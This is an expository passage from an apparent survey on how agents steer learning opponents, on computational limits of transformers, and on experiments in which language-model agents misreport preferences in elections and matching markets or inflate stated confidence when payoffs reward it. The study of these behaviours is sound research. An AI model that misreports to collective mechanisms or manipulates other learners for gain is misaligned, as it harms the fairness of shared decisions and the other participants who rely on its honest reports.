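Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that the Stackelberg value is easy to compute. For each learner action, the optimizer finds the best mixture that makes that action a best response. Each step is a linear program (maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints), which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time.

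Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to $V$ per round in a long game against any no-regret learner, without announcing anything. They assume only that every learner action is sometimes worth playing.

In the proof, the optimizer makes the desired response slightly better for the learner than the alternatives. If the optimizer in the example plays Down 51% of the time, the learner loses 0.02 points on average whenever it plays Left. A no-regret learner can incur such losses in only a vanishing share of rounds, so it nearly always plays Right, and the optimizer gets about 3.49.

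Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can't average more than $V$ per round in the long run if the learner has only two actions, as in this example, or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

### A game that rewards patience

An optimizer can sometimes do much better than $V$ against a mean-based learner that has three actions. Here is Deng and colleagues' example, with 0.1 in place of a small quantity that shrinks as the game gets longer. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first.

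| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which earns it 2 points. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 points. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 points even if the learner plays Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

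Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. Ignoring ties, the game goes as follows:

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Learner's totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
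| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The optimizer earns 0.9 points per round instead of 0. In the original version, the average approaches 1 as the game gets longer.

The optimizer earns nothing in the first 500 rounds, but they leave Mid with a very low total payoff. Mid is the best response to Bottom in every later round, yet its total catches up with Right's only at the very end. The plan also depends on stopping in time. If the game continued and the optimizer kept playing Bottom, Mid's total would pass Right's, the learner would switch to Mid, and the optimizer would lose 2 points per round.

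The learner has no regret. It gains 50 points, loses them and then earns nothing, for a total of 0. Always playing Mid or Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450.

But the learner would have gained 450 points by playing Mid every time it played Right. A learner's swap regret is the most it could have gained by consistently replacing some actions with others. Deng and colleagues proved that if swap regret grows more slowly than $T$, the optimizer can't earn more than about $V$ per round. So the optimizer's potential gain depends heavily on its opponent's learning rule.

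### How hard it is to find the best plan

Unlike the example, most games have no obvious plan. Deng and colleagues describe the general task as a control problem. The learner's state is its list of totals, and each optimizer move changes that state. The optimizer wants a sequence of moves that keeps the learner, for as much of the game as possible, in states where its response is profitable for the optimizer. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best sequence.

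Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) gave the first hardness result in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*. Their learner uses fictitious play, so it always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. They proved that finding the best plan against this learner is NP-hard by translating the Hamiltonian cycle problem into a game. That problem asks whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start.

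In the game, the optimizer chooses links in a network and the learner chooses points. The payoffs lead the learner to the point where the optimizer's last link ended, and the optimizer earns 1 by choosing a link that leaves from there. Each point also has an alarm, a learner action that gains 0.85 whenever the optimizer leaves that point. If the optimizer leaves the same point twice, the alarm's total reaches 1.7, which is higher than any other action's total, so the learner switches to the alarm and the optimizer earns nothing against it. With $n$ points and $n+1$ rounds, the optimizer can earn 1 in every round only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

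The paper acknowledges two weaknesses in this result. The result only shows that it is hard to tell a perfect score from one a single point lower, a difference that hardly matters in a long game. Also, fictitious play isn't a no-regret rule, so a more sensible learner might be easier to plan against.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, removed both weaknesses. They proved that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time optimizer can always get within $cT$ points of the best plan against multiplicative weights, where $T$ is the number of rounds. This holds even when the learner adapts very slowly and the number of actions is an arbitrarily small fixed power of $T$.

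The proof uses a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. The optimizer earns most by playing each leg of a good tour for many rounds before moving to the next. The main step of the proof only rules out an efficient method that guarantees more than 1,069/1,070 of the best reward, so on its own it does not rule out one that always gets 99%.

### Activate a vertex, then harvest it

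Both proofs restrict the optimizer to choosing a single action in each round. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that the problem remains hard when the optimizer can mix actions, even though mixing makes the Stackelberg value easy to compute. Unless P equals NP, an efficient optimizer that can mix still can't always get within $cT$ of the best plan that doesn't mix. The result also covers a broad class of mean-based learners, not just multiplicative weights.

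The construction starts from the independent set problem, where the goal is to choose as many points (vertices) in a network as possible with no link between any two of them. For each vertex, the optimizer has one action that activates it and another that harvests it. The optimizer also has a setup action. The learner has a rewarding action and an alarm for each vertex, an alarm for each link, and a neutral action whose payoff is always 0.

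The optimizer earns a point only when it harvests a vertex while the learner plays that vertex's rewarding action. The table below shows how the learner's totals change for one vertex, using convenient numbers. The alarms belong to the vertex itself and to its links to vertices that the optimizer hasn't activated.

| Stage | Rounds | Rewarding action's total | Alarms' totals | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
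| Setup, once for the whole game | 100 per vertex in the network | 0 to −100 | 0 to −150 | 0 |
| Activate | 150 | −100 to 50 | −150 to 0 | 0 |
| Harvest | 50 | 50 to 0 | stay at 0 | about 50 |

After harvesting one vertex, the optimizer can repeat the last two stages with another vertex that isn't linked to the first. But if it activates a linked vertex, the alarm for their link rises to 150 while the new vertex's rewarding action reaches only 50. The learner then plays the alarm, and the optimizer earns nothing. So a larger independent set lets the optimizer earn more.

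The harder part of the proof is showing that no other plan avoids this restriction. An optimizer that plays mixed strategies could activate many vertices a little at a time, in any order. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show how to extract an independent set from any plan, using only how much the plan has activated each vertex at each stage of the setup. The plan's reward is at most roughly proportional to the size of the largest set extracted this way. A method for finding good plans would therefore also find large independent sets.

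Dinur and Safra had already proved that, for certain networks, it is NP-hard to tell those with a large independent set from those whose largest independent set is at most 1/128 of that size. This gap is much wider than the one in the travelling salesman proof. Together with the bounds on the optimizer's reward, it implies that no efficient method can guarantee 30% of the best reward in these games unless P equals NP.

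The Stackelberg value is also of little help here. The optimizer can make a rewarding action a best response only by harvesting the corresponding vertex so rarely that it earns at most $1/(2N)$ per round, where $N$ is the number of vertices. This bound goes to zero as the games get larger, while the best plan for a network with a large independent set still earns a fixed amount per round.

However, these games are carefully constructed. They grow with the number of rounds, and their payoffs must balance precisely for the alarms to work. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much random noise in the payoffs the result can withstand. The answer matters a lot for how far the result applies in practice, because a single random voter was enough to make the hardest elections easy in Walsh's experiments.

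### Why zero-sum games are easy

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a value $v$, the highest average payoff per round that the optimizer can guarantee itself no matter how the learner plays.

An optimizer that can predict the learner's next mixed strategy can play a best response to it, which earns at least $v$ each round. The learner's losses are the optimizer's gains, so the optimizer's total over $T$ rounds is at most $vT$ plus the bound on the learner's regret. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use these two bounds to show that choosing the best move one round at a time comes within the regret bound of the best possible long-term plan.

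In matching pennies, for example, both players choose heads or tails, and the optimizer wins a point if they match and loses one if they don't, so $v$ is 0. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis consider an optimizer that alternates between tails and heads against a learner that uses multiplicative weights. After each tails, the learner becomes slightly more likely to play heads, and the optimizer then plays heads. With a learning rate of 0.1, the optimizer gains about 50 points in 1,000 rounds. A learner that tuned its rate to a game of this length would use about 0.026, which would reduce the gain to about 13 points.

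Looking only one round ahead can fail badly in other games. In the first example, an optimizer that does this always plays Up and earns 2 points per round instead of 3.5. In the vertex game, setup and activation earn nothing directly, so such an optimizer would have no reason to begin setup.

### Some gain is often cheap

The hardness results apply to finding near-optimal plans in every game. A much weaker plan is usually enough to profit from a learner. An agent can compute the Stackelberg value in polynomial time and earn nearly that much against any no-regret learner, although in the vertex game this can be a tiny share of the best possible payoff.

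Efficient methods also get close to the best total in some types of game. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman name auctions, contracts and games in which one player chooses what information to reveal. For auctions, Braverman and co-authors showed in 2018 that a seller can extract nearly everything the goods are worth to a mean-based buyer.

Small games are easy to solve because multiplicative weights responds only to how often the optimizer has played each action, not to the order. With two optimizer actions and 1,000 rounds, there are $2^{1000}$ possible sequences of moves but only about 500,000 distinct situations. An ordinary program can work backwards through these situations to find the best sequence. This method works for both of the payoff tables above. It becomes impractical with many actions, because ten actions can produce more than $10^{21}$ different sets of counts after 1,000 rounds.

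A learner can also protect itself. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) describes an efficient learning rule for games in which the learner has a limited budget. The learner doesn't need to know the game in advance. Whatever the optimizer does, its expected total payoff exceeds a version of the Stackelberg value for such games by at most order $\sqrt{T}$. The optimizer therefore gains almost nothing from elaborate steering, however much computing power it has.

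### What a language model can compute

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every part of the text in parallel. This makes transformers efficient to train, but it limits how many steps of a calculation can build on one another before the model answers.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) makes this limit precise. A transformer that answers immediately, using numbers of realistic precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of polynomial size can solve with a fixed number of layers of basic logic and majority votes. Adding up a learner's past payoffs and finding the largest total is in this class. But linear programming is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, and most theorists doubt that TC⁰ contains all of those problems. So a model that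 answers immediately probably can't compute the Stackelberg value in every large game, even though an ordinary program can.

Written reasoning changes this because a model can write down intermediate results and read them back. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that the benefit depends on how many steps the model writes. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, a slightly idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that the model remains within TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only logarithmically.

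Making a model larger is a much less effective way around the limit than letting it reason for longer. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, a model with a fixed number of layers probably can't escape TC⁰ unless the width of those layers grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. Adding layers helps more, since even logarithmic growth in their number with input length makes some problems solvable that probably lie outside TC⁰. An agent that can run code avoids the limit if it can write the right program.

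As with voting, NP-hardness limits models of any size. Written reasoning doesn't change that, because a transformer that writes polynomially many steps can solve only polynomial-time problems. More computing power often extends the range of solvable games only slightly. If a search takes $2^n$ steps for a network with $n$ vertices, a model with a thousand times as much computing power can handle about ten more vertices in the same time.

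These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, but training may not find those weights. Larger models could therefore still be better at steering, because a small model might be able to represent a good method without ever learning it, while a larger one learns it easily. A survey of this work, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), describes relating the formal results to trained models as a central challenge for the field.

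Researchers could most easily test opponent shaping by language models in small games, where missing information is probably a bigger obstacle than computation. The theorems above assume the optimizer knows its opponent's payoffs and learning rule, but a real agent may have to infer these from the opponent's moves, which can take a very long time. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli found games in which learning the Stackelberg strategy against some mean-based learners takes exponentially many rounds.

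An agent needs fewer rounds if it aims for a strategy that no small change would improve. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) gives a method for approximating such a strategy when the learner's payoffs are unknown. The number of rounds required grows only polynomially with the size of the game, but exponentially with the accuracy required. Experimenting is difficult because a mean-based learner responds to the whole history of play, so each experiment has a lasting effect on the behaviour the agent is trying to understand.

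## Experiments with a computable right answer: voting and matching

In a small election, a program can try every ballot a voter could submit and find all the profitable misreports, so worst-case complexity doesn't matter. Researchers call such a program an oracle.

With an oracle for a small election, the experimenter knows in advance whether an AI agent can benefit by misreporting its preferences and which ballots achieve this, so nobody has to judge whether the agent's explanation sounds strategic. If the agent sees all the other ballots, it also doesn't have to guess how others will vote. Elections in which no misreport helps are useful too, because they test whether the agent misreports anyway.

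### Training small networks to misreport

The largest experiment of this kind used no language models. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks of 26 sizes to vote dishonestly in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. They used network size to measure how hard a voting rule is to manipulate, expecting that networks would need more adjustable weights to learn to manipulate the harder rules.

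The experiments covered eight voting rules. Four are plurality, Borda, instant runoff and minimax (also called maximin). Black's rule elects the candidate who beats every other head to head, if there is one, and otherwise the Borda winner. Nanson's rule repeatedly removes the candidates with below-average Borda scores. Split Cycle and Stable Voting are recent rules based on the margins in head-to-head contests.

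The networks never saw the other ballots. Each received the values that its voter placed on the candidates, plus one of six kinds of information about the election:

- each candidate's number of first places
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the winner of every head-to-head contest
- the margin of every head-to-head contest
- the order of those margins from smallest to largest
- the winner or winners if everybody votes honestly

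For each training election, a program had access to all the ballots and labelled the rankings that would give the voter the best result. The network produced a probability for every possible ranking, and training increased the probabilities of the labelled ones. In the final test, the network submitted the ranking to which it gave the highest probability.

Holliday and colleagues scored each submitted ranking by its profitability. In the notation used earlier for a profitable misreport, this is

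$$\frac{u_i\big(f(r_i', r_{-i})\big) - u_i\big(f(\theta_i, r_{-i})\big)}{\max_x u_i(x) - \min_x u_i(x)},$$

where $x$ ranges over the candidates. If several candidates tie, the voter's value for the outcome is the average of her values for them. Suppose a voter values the candidates at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and an honest ballot elects the middle one. A misreport that produces a tie between her top two candidates is worth 0.7 on average, so its profitability is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the misreport accidentally elects her least favourite, its profitability is −0.5. Averaging over thousands of elections shows whether a network gains overall, whereas counting its misreports would give it credit for those that achieve nothing.

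Borda was easy to manipulate. Networks could do it profitably even when they knew only who won each head-to-head contest, and it took smaller networks than Stable Voting did. With six candidates, the networks could barely manipulate Stable Voting when there were 11 voters but did better with 10. An even number of voters allows exact ties between two candidates, and a single ballot can break them.

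In elections with six candidates, networks that saw only how many first-place votes each candidate received couldn't profitably manipulate any voting rule except plurality and possibly Borda, whatever the networks' size.

Holliday and colleagues compared each network with an ideal manipulator that sees every ballot and always submits the best one. The ideal manipulator gained more under instant runoff than under some of the other rules, but the networks gained little. A likely reason is that a voter must predict both which candidates will be eliminated and where their ballots will go next. First-place counts don't show voters' later choices, and head-to-head results don't show which candidates are close to elimination. Still, networks given only the winner under honest voting achieved between 30% and 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain.

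As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator's gain increased, but the networks achieved a smaller share of it. Worst-case complexity was a poor predictor of which rules the networks could learn to manipulate. Nanson's rule is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, but the networks gained by manipulating it in two of the three kinds of simulated election. In the third, where voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks failed to gain by manipulating Nanson, minimax or Split Cycle.

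This is decent evidence about which voting rules contain patterns that are easy to learn, but much weaker evidence about language models. Holliday and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of rule, number of voters, number of candidates and kind of information, and gave it the right answers for many elections. A language model typically gets a description of the rule and one election, with no labelled examples. But it might recognise the rule from its training text, or write a short program that tries every ballot.

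### A benchmark for language model voters

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for language models made up of 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates. The voting rules are plurality, Borda, instant runoff, Copeland and approval voting, in which each voter approves any number of candidates and the one with the most approvals wins. The model plays one voter and is given that voter's true ranking of the candidates, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule.

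In half of the elections, the agent can gain by misreporting its preferences. The designers chose this split because such opportunities can be rare in randomly generated elections, and most of the test would then measure only whether the agent refrains from misreporting when it has nothing to gain.

Each model faces every election under four prompts:

- The sincere prompt asks it to vote according to its true preferences.
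- The strategic prompt permits any valid ballot and sets the goal of electing the best possible winner.
- The civic prompt reminds it that honest voting is important for collective decisions.
- The expert prompt casts it as a specialist in voting theory and asks for the ballot with the best achievable result.

A run with four models would therefore produce 9,600 ballots.

Let $M$ be the set of profitable misreports in an election. Let $S = 1$ if the model's ballot elects someone it prefers to the honest winner, $O = 1$ if its ballot is valid and achieves the best possible result, and $A = 1$ if its ballot is valid but differs from the honest one. Each indicator is otherwise 0. The main measures are

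$$\begin{aligned}
\text{discovery rate} &= P(S = 1 \mid M \neq \emptyset)\\
\text{optimal manipulation rate} &= P(O = 1 \mid M \neq \emptyset)\\
\text{near-miss rate} &= P(A = 1,\ S = 0 \mid M \neq \emptyset)\\
\text{false manipulation rate} &= P(A = 1 \mid M = \emptyset).
\end{aligned}$$

The benchmark also counts invalid ballots and measures how many places the winner moves up the model's true ranking. "Near miss" covers every failed misreport, including those that make the result worse, so the name is slightly too favorable.

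The Borda example, with its six possible ballots, is the same size as the smallest elections in the benchmark. Submitting a-c-b, the only ballot that elects the voter's favourite, would count as a discovery. Each of the other four dishonest ballots would count as a near miss, and the honest ballot would count as neither.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report baselines for simple policies but no results for language models, and nobody appears to have published any since. An honest voter scores zero on every measure. The oracle has a discovery rate of 100% and a false manipulation rate of 0%, and it improves the winner by an average of 1.26 places when a profitable misreport exists. A voter who picks a valid ballot at random has a discovery rate of 22.01% and a false manipulation rate of 92.76%. The false manipulation rate is high because a random ballot is rarely the honest one. With five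 candidates, only one of the 120 rankings is honest.

The random voter's discovery rate also depends on the rule:

| Rule | Random voter's discovery rate |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 29.93% |
| Plurality | 26.94% |
| Copeland | 21.72% |
| Approval | 18.65% |
| Borda | 12.81% |

These differences in chance rates affect comparisons between rules. Finding 30% of opportunities is no better than chance under instant runoff, but more than twice the chance rate under Borda. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues predict that models will find more opportunities under plurality than under instant runoff, although the chance rate is slightly lower under plurality.

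The false manipulation rate also needs careful interpretation. Plurality counts only first places, but the benchmark asks for a full ranking, so a model that accidentally swaps its fourth and fifth choices has misreported without affecting the result. In approval voting, the benchmark defines an honest ballot as approval of the top half of the candidates, rounded up. With three candidates, that means two, so a model that approves only its favourite is counted as misreporting even though its ballot is consistent with its true ranking. Separating harmless changes from harmful ones would fix most of this.

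A bigger limitation is that none of the four prompts simply describes the election and asks for a ballot. Two encourage honesty, and the other two tell the model to get the best winner. The benchmark can therefore measure whether a model works out a misreport when told to pursue its interests, and how much an appeal to honesty reduces misreporting, but not how often the model would misreport without either instruction.

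The design also leaves models little room to reason. Every prompt asks for the ballot alone and limits each answer to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), which is too few to write out the results of 120 ballots. A low discovery rate would show that a model doesn't find the answer quickly, but the same model might find it easily with more reasoning or a code interpreter.

### Discovering more while understanding less

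A model can raise its discovery rate just by misreporting more often. Suppose two models, A and B, each vote in 100 elections where some misreport would help the model and 100 where none would.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful misreports | 40 | 30 |
| Failed misreports where a profitable one existed | 50 | 5 |
| Honest ballots where a profitable misreport existed | 10 | 65 |
| Misreports where none could pay | 70 | 5 |
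| Discovery rate | 40% | 30% |
| False manipulation rate | 70% | 5% |
| Share of all misreports that pay | 25% | 75% |

Model A misreports 160 times and succeeds 40 times, while Model B misreports 40 times and succeeds 30 times. Ranking the models by discovery rate alone would put A first, even though B is much better at recognising when a misreport will work.

When an election in the benchmark has a profitable misreport, a randomly chosen dishonest ballot succeeds about 24% of the time. Model A's misreports succeed in 44% of such elections and Model B's in 86%, so both do better than chance.

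The difference would be larger where opportunities are rare. If only one election in ten had a profitable misreport, about 6% of A's misreports would be profitable, compared with 38% of B's. Someone choosing an agent to vote on their behalf would probably prefer B for its restraint. But B might be the more worrying model in the long run. It leaves 65 opportunities unused, and if it is reluctant to use them rather than unable to find them, a different prompt could make it a very effective manipulator.

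### How language models have voted so far

Earlier studies of language models as voters had other aims. *LLM Voting* (2024) compared GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 with people in a participatory budgeting exercise, in which residents vote on which public projects to fund. The models differed from people in how many projects they approved and in how consistent they were across voting methods. Giving the models personas made them more self-interested than the human voters. But the study had no oracle, so it can't show whether any voter gained by misreporting their preferences.

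*The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) comes closer to strategic voting. Groups of 40 agents, all running either GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1, decided whether to accept a candidate whose quality they couldn't observe directly, though each agent had a private clue. Five agents always favoured the candidate, three always opposed it, and the other 32 wanted to accept it only if it was qualified. When the groups voted twice and saw the first result in between, they more often reached the decision an informed majority would have made. A vote can inform other voters in this setup, so a surprising vote isn't necessarily an attempt to manipulate.

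A simpler mechanism gives clearer evidence of misreporting. In the October 2026 experiment reported in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language model agents reported how confident they were in their answers. The researchers kept each answer, its supporting evidence and the agent's initial confidence fixed, and changed only the payoffs. When the mechanism selected the agents with the highest reported confidence, reported confidence was 0.218 higher than after a neutral request to report again, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection.

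The researchers then added a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the actual result, so agents score best on average by stating their true confidence. The rise shrank to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

So language models do misreport to a mechanism when the payoffs reward it. The right misreport was easy to find here, because the agent only had to report a higher number. Finding one is harder in an election, because most dishonest ballots don't help the voter.

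### Five ways to match students with schools

Matching markets offer a test that is closer to an election in difficulty. A matching mechanism assigns people to places without using prices, as when students submit ranked lists of schools and each school has a priority order over students. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five mechanisms:

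- Deferred acceptance sends each student's application to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally holds the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, and places become final only when nobody else gets rejected.
- The Boston mechanism works in the same way except that every acceptance is final immediately. A student who gets rejected by a first choice may find that the second is already full.
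- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance first runs deferred acceptance. It then looks for a student who temporarily held a place, kept somebody else out and later lost it anyway, deletes that school from the student's list and runs the procedure again.
- Random serial dictatorship puts the students in a random order and gives each their favourite remaining school.
- Top trading cycles has each student point to their favourite school and each school to its highest-priority student. Students in a closed loop get the school they point to, and the process repeats with everyone else.

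Deferred acceptance, random serial dictatorship and top trading cycles are strategyproof for the students. The Boston mechanism and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance are not.

The mechanisms can produce very different results from the same lists. The table shows the results for one of the markets that Hoshino and colleagues used, which has five students and five schools with one place each.

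| | Boston, all honest | Boston, Student 5 misreports | Deferred acceptance, all honest | Efficiency-adjusted, all honest | Top trading cycles, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 1st choice | 1st | 5th | 5th | 1st |
| Student 2 | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| Student 3 | 1st | 5th | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| Student 4 | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| Student 5 | 5th | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 5th |

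Under the Boston mechanism, if Student 5 ranks schools honestly, they apply to a popular school, lose the place to Student 4, and are left with their last choice. Student 5 can do better by listing their fourth choice first. They have higher priority there than Student 3, so they get the place, and Student 3 drops from their first choice to their last.

If everybody is honest, top trading cycles gives the same result as Boston and again leaves Student 5 with their last choice, but under top trading cycles no misreport can help Student 5. Deferred acceptance gives Student 5 their fourth choice without their needing to misreport.

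### When agents told the truth

The agents were GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, and a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models now outperform both. Hoshino and colleagues gave each agent the mechanism's rules and everyone's preferences and priorities, which makes misreporting as easy as possible. They used five sets of preferences and described the market as a job market, a high-school entrance system or a nursery allocation. They ran each combination 100 times.

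They defined truth-telling as submitting a list identical to the true one. The table compares the agents with people in earlier experiments that Hoshino and colleagues cite.

| Mechanism | Strategyproof for students | Agents' truth-telling | People's truth-telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Top trading cycles | yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
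| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Boston | no | much the lowest | low |

The agents' figures for both forms of deferred acceptance are averages over two sets of preferences. Hoshino and colleagues took these preferences from the human experiment that produced the 55% and 70% figures.

Misreporting can't help an agent under a strategyproof mechanism, so every misreport there counts as a false manipulation. The agents made very few of these errors under random serial dictatorship and relatively few under deferred acceptance. They misreported far more under Boston, where misreporting can help. This pattern shows that the agents were responding to the mechanism, since a model that was always honest or misreported at random wouldn't produce it.

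But the agents may have been recalling what they had read about deferred acceptance. The prompts didn't name the mechanisms or say that honesty was the best strategy, yet Hoshino and colleagues found that some agents did both in their written reasoning. Deferred acceptance is one of the most famous procedures in economics, and a model that recognises it can recall the right answer without working it out. An experimenter could separate recall from reasoning by inventing an unfamiliar mechanism with the same incentives.

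Top trading cycles is the main exception to the theory. Gemini was generally less truthful under it than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, although only top trading cycles is strategyproof of the two. The reverse was true of GPT-5.2. The agents also told the truth less often when the market was described as being about jobs rather than schools or nurseries, even though nothing else had changed.

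The comparison between the two forms of deferred acceptance may be flawed, because the example prompt that Hoshino and colleagues print for the ordinary form also contains the extra steps of the efficiency-adjusted form. If the agents saw that prompt, both groups had the same instructions. The extra steps are probably a printing error, because the agents told the truth significantly more often under ordinary deferred acceptance in almost every condition, which would be unlikely if their instructions were identical.

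Hoshino and colleagues cite a review of human experiments in which truth-telling rates under deferred acceptance ranged from 30% to 70%. The agents' rate was 95%, so their lead over people could be anywhere from 25 to 65 points, depending on which experiment is used for comparison.

### Gains under Boston, misfires under a more complicated rule

Agents usually did well when they misreported under the Boston mechanism. Hoshino and colleagues compared each agent's result with what it would have received if everyone had been honest. In the market from the table above, Student 5 misreported often and usually did at least as well as in the honest case, as did two students in another market. According to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), nearly every experiment with people has found that they misreport more under Boston than under deferred acceptance or top trading cycles. But Hoshino and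 colleagues cite work by Featherstone and Niederle in which people submitted dishonest lists but did not find the best ones.

Comparing with a fully honest market isn't quite the right test, because all five agents choose at once. An agent can end up better off because someone else misreported, or worse off despite making a good choice. In the example, Student 3 could respond to Student 5's misreport by listing first a school where it has the highest priority. Student 3 would then avoid its last choice but displace Student 4. A stricter analysis would keep the other four lists as submitted and test whether an honest list would have served the agent better. A program could check this for every list in the experiment, since each agent had only 120 full rankings to choose from.

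Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, the agents' misreports often made their results worse, even in markets where a profitable one existed. One of those markets shows why. Student 2 truly ranks the schools E, A, B, D, C and gets B, the third choice, if everybody is honest. School D gives Student 2 the highest priority. If Student 2 moves D up to second place, the mechanism runs as follows:

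1. School D provisionally holds Student 4 and rejects Student 5, who then applies to E and displaces Student 2.
2. Student 2 applies to D and displaces Student 4, who moves to B.
3. Student 4 held D temporarily and kept Student 5 out, so the mechanism deletes D from Student 4's list and starts again.
4. This time D accepts Student 5, who no longer applies to E, and Student 2 gets E.

Student 2 gets its first choice by ranking D, its fourth choice, above its true position. Moving D up to third place also works. But if Student 2 ranks D first, as would be natural under the Boston mechanism, D accepts it immediately, which is a worse result than Student 2 would have got by ranking honestly.

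To find this misreport, an agent has to work through the whole procedure twice. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents misunderstood the rules or reasoned too elaborately about them. The agents may simply have been unable to calculate the matching reliably. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) tested how well open models compute matchings themselves and found that performance depended on the prompt and that no prompt worked best for every model. An obvious next experiment would be to let GPT-5.2 reason at length or run the mechanism in code.

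The results for the Boston mechanism and the more complicated mechanism related to it are therefore consistent with the theory. These models could find a misreport when it was obvious from the priorities, but often got it wrong when they had to simulate a chain of consequences. Hoshino and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance but added this analysis after the experiment, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

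### Thinking harder can produce worse misreports

Weaker models misreport their preferences even when it can't help them. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B on deferred acceptance in markets with four students and four schools. They chose models that could understand the task but still made enough mistakes to study. All four models submitted some false preference lists.

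Zhu and colleagues measured error as the share of pairs of schools that a list put in the wrong order, which averaged 4.2%. Four schools make six pairs, so about one pair was reversed for every four lists, and at most about a quarter of the lists could have been false. This is hard to compare exactly with the newer models' 95% truth-telling rate, but misreporting could have been quite a lot more common than in those models.

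Telling the agents that a rejection passes their application to the next choice almost eliminated the errors, reducing the average error to 0.2%. Laying out the possible outcomes instead roughly halved the error. Prompting the agents to plan through the rounds, or to think about what the other students believed, made their choices worse overall.

An agent told to think about its rivals may look more cunning when it misreports more often, but under a strategyproof mechanism it is only making more mistakes. This is a reason to test agents both where a misreport can help them and where it can't. Zhu and colleagues also tested a group of more capable models and found them already close to truthful, which left little for a better explanation to improve.

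## Experiments in repeated games: influence through moves

Language models can learn to steer a learning opponent using only their moves when researchers train them to. It is much less clear whether they do this when someone just describes a game and asks them to play well.

### Training a model to shape its opponent

Researchers had trained small neural networks to shape opponents for years before anyone tried it with a language model. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) explain why the earlier methods didn't transfer. LOLA (2018) calculates how an agent's moves will change the opponent's next update, which requires knowing the opponent's learning rule. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that the computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters. M-FOS (2022)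 learns from experience how opponents change, but needs a second agent to control the first. SHAPER needs only one agent, but relies on a recurrent network to carry an internal memory from one game to the next, which a transformer doesn't have.

Garcia Segura and colleagues' method, ShapeLLM, puts the memory in the prompt instead. Before each move, the shaping agent (the shaper) sees the last round's moves and a running count of every outcome so far, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The count carries over when a new game starts, so it reflects how the opponent's behaviour is changing. Training works as follows:

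1. The shaper and its opponent play an episode of 20 rounds.
2. The opponent updates its weights to increase its payoff per episode.
3. They repeat this until they have played five episodes.
4. The shaper updates its own weights once, to increase its total payoff over all five.

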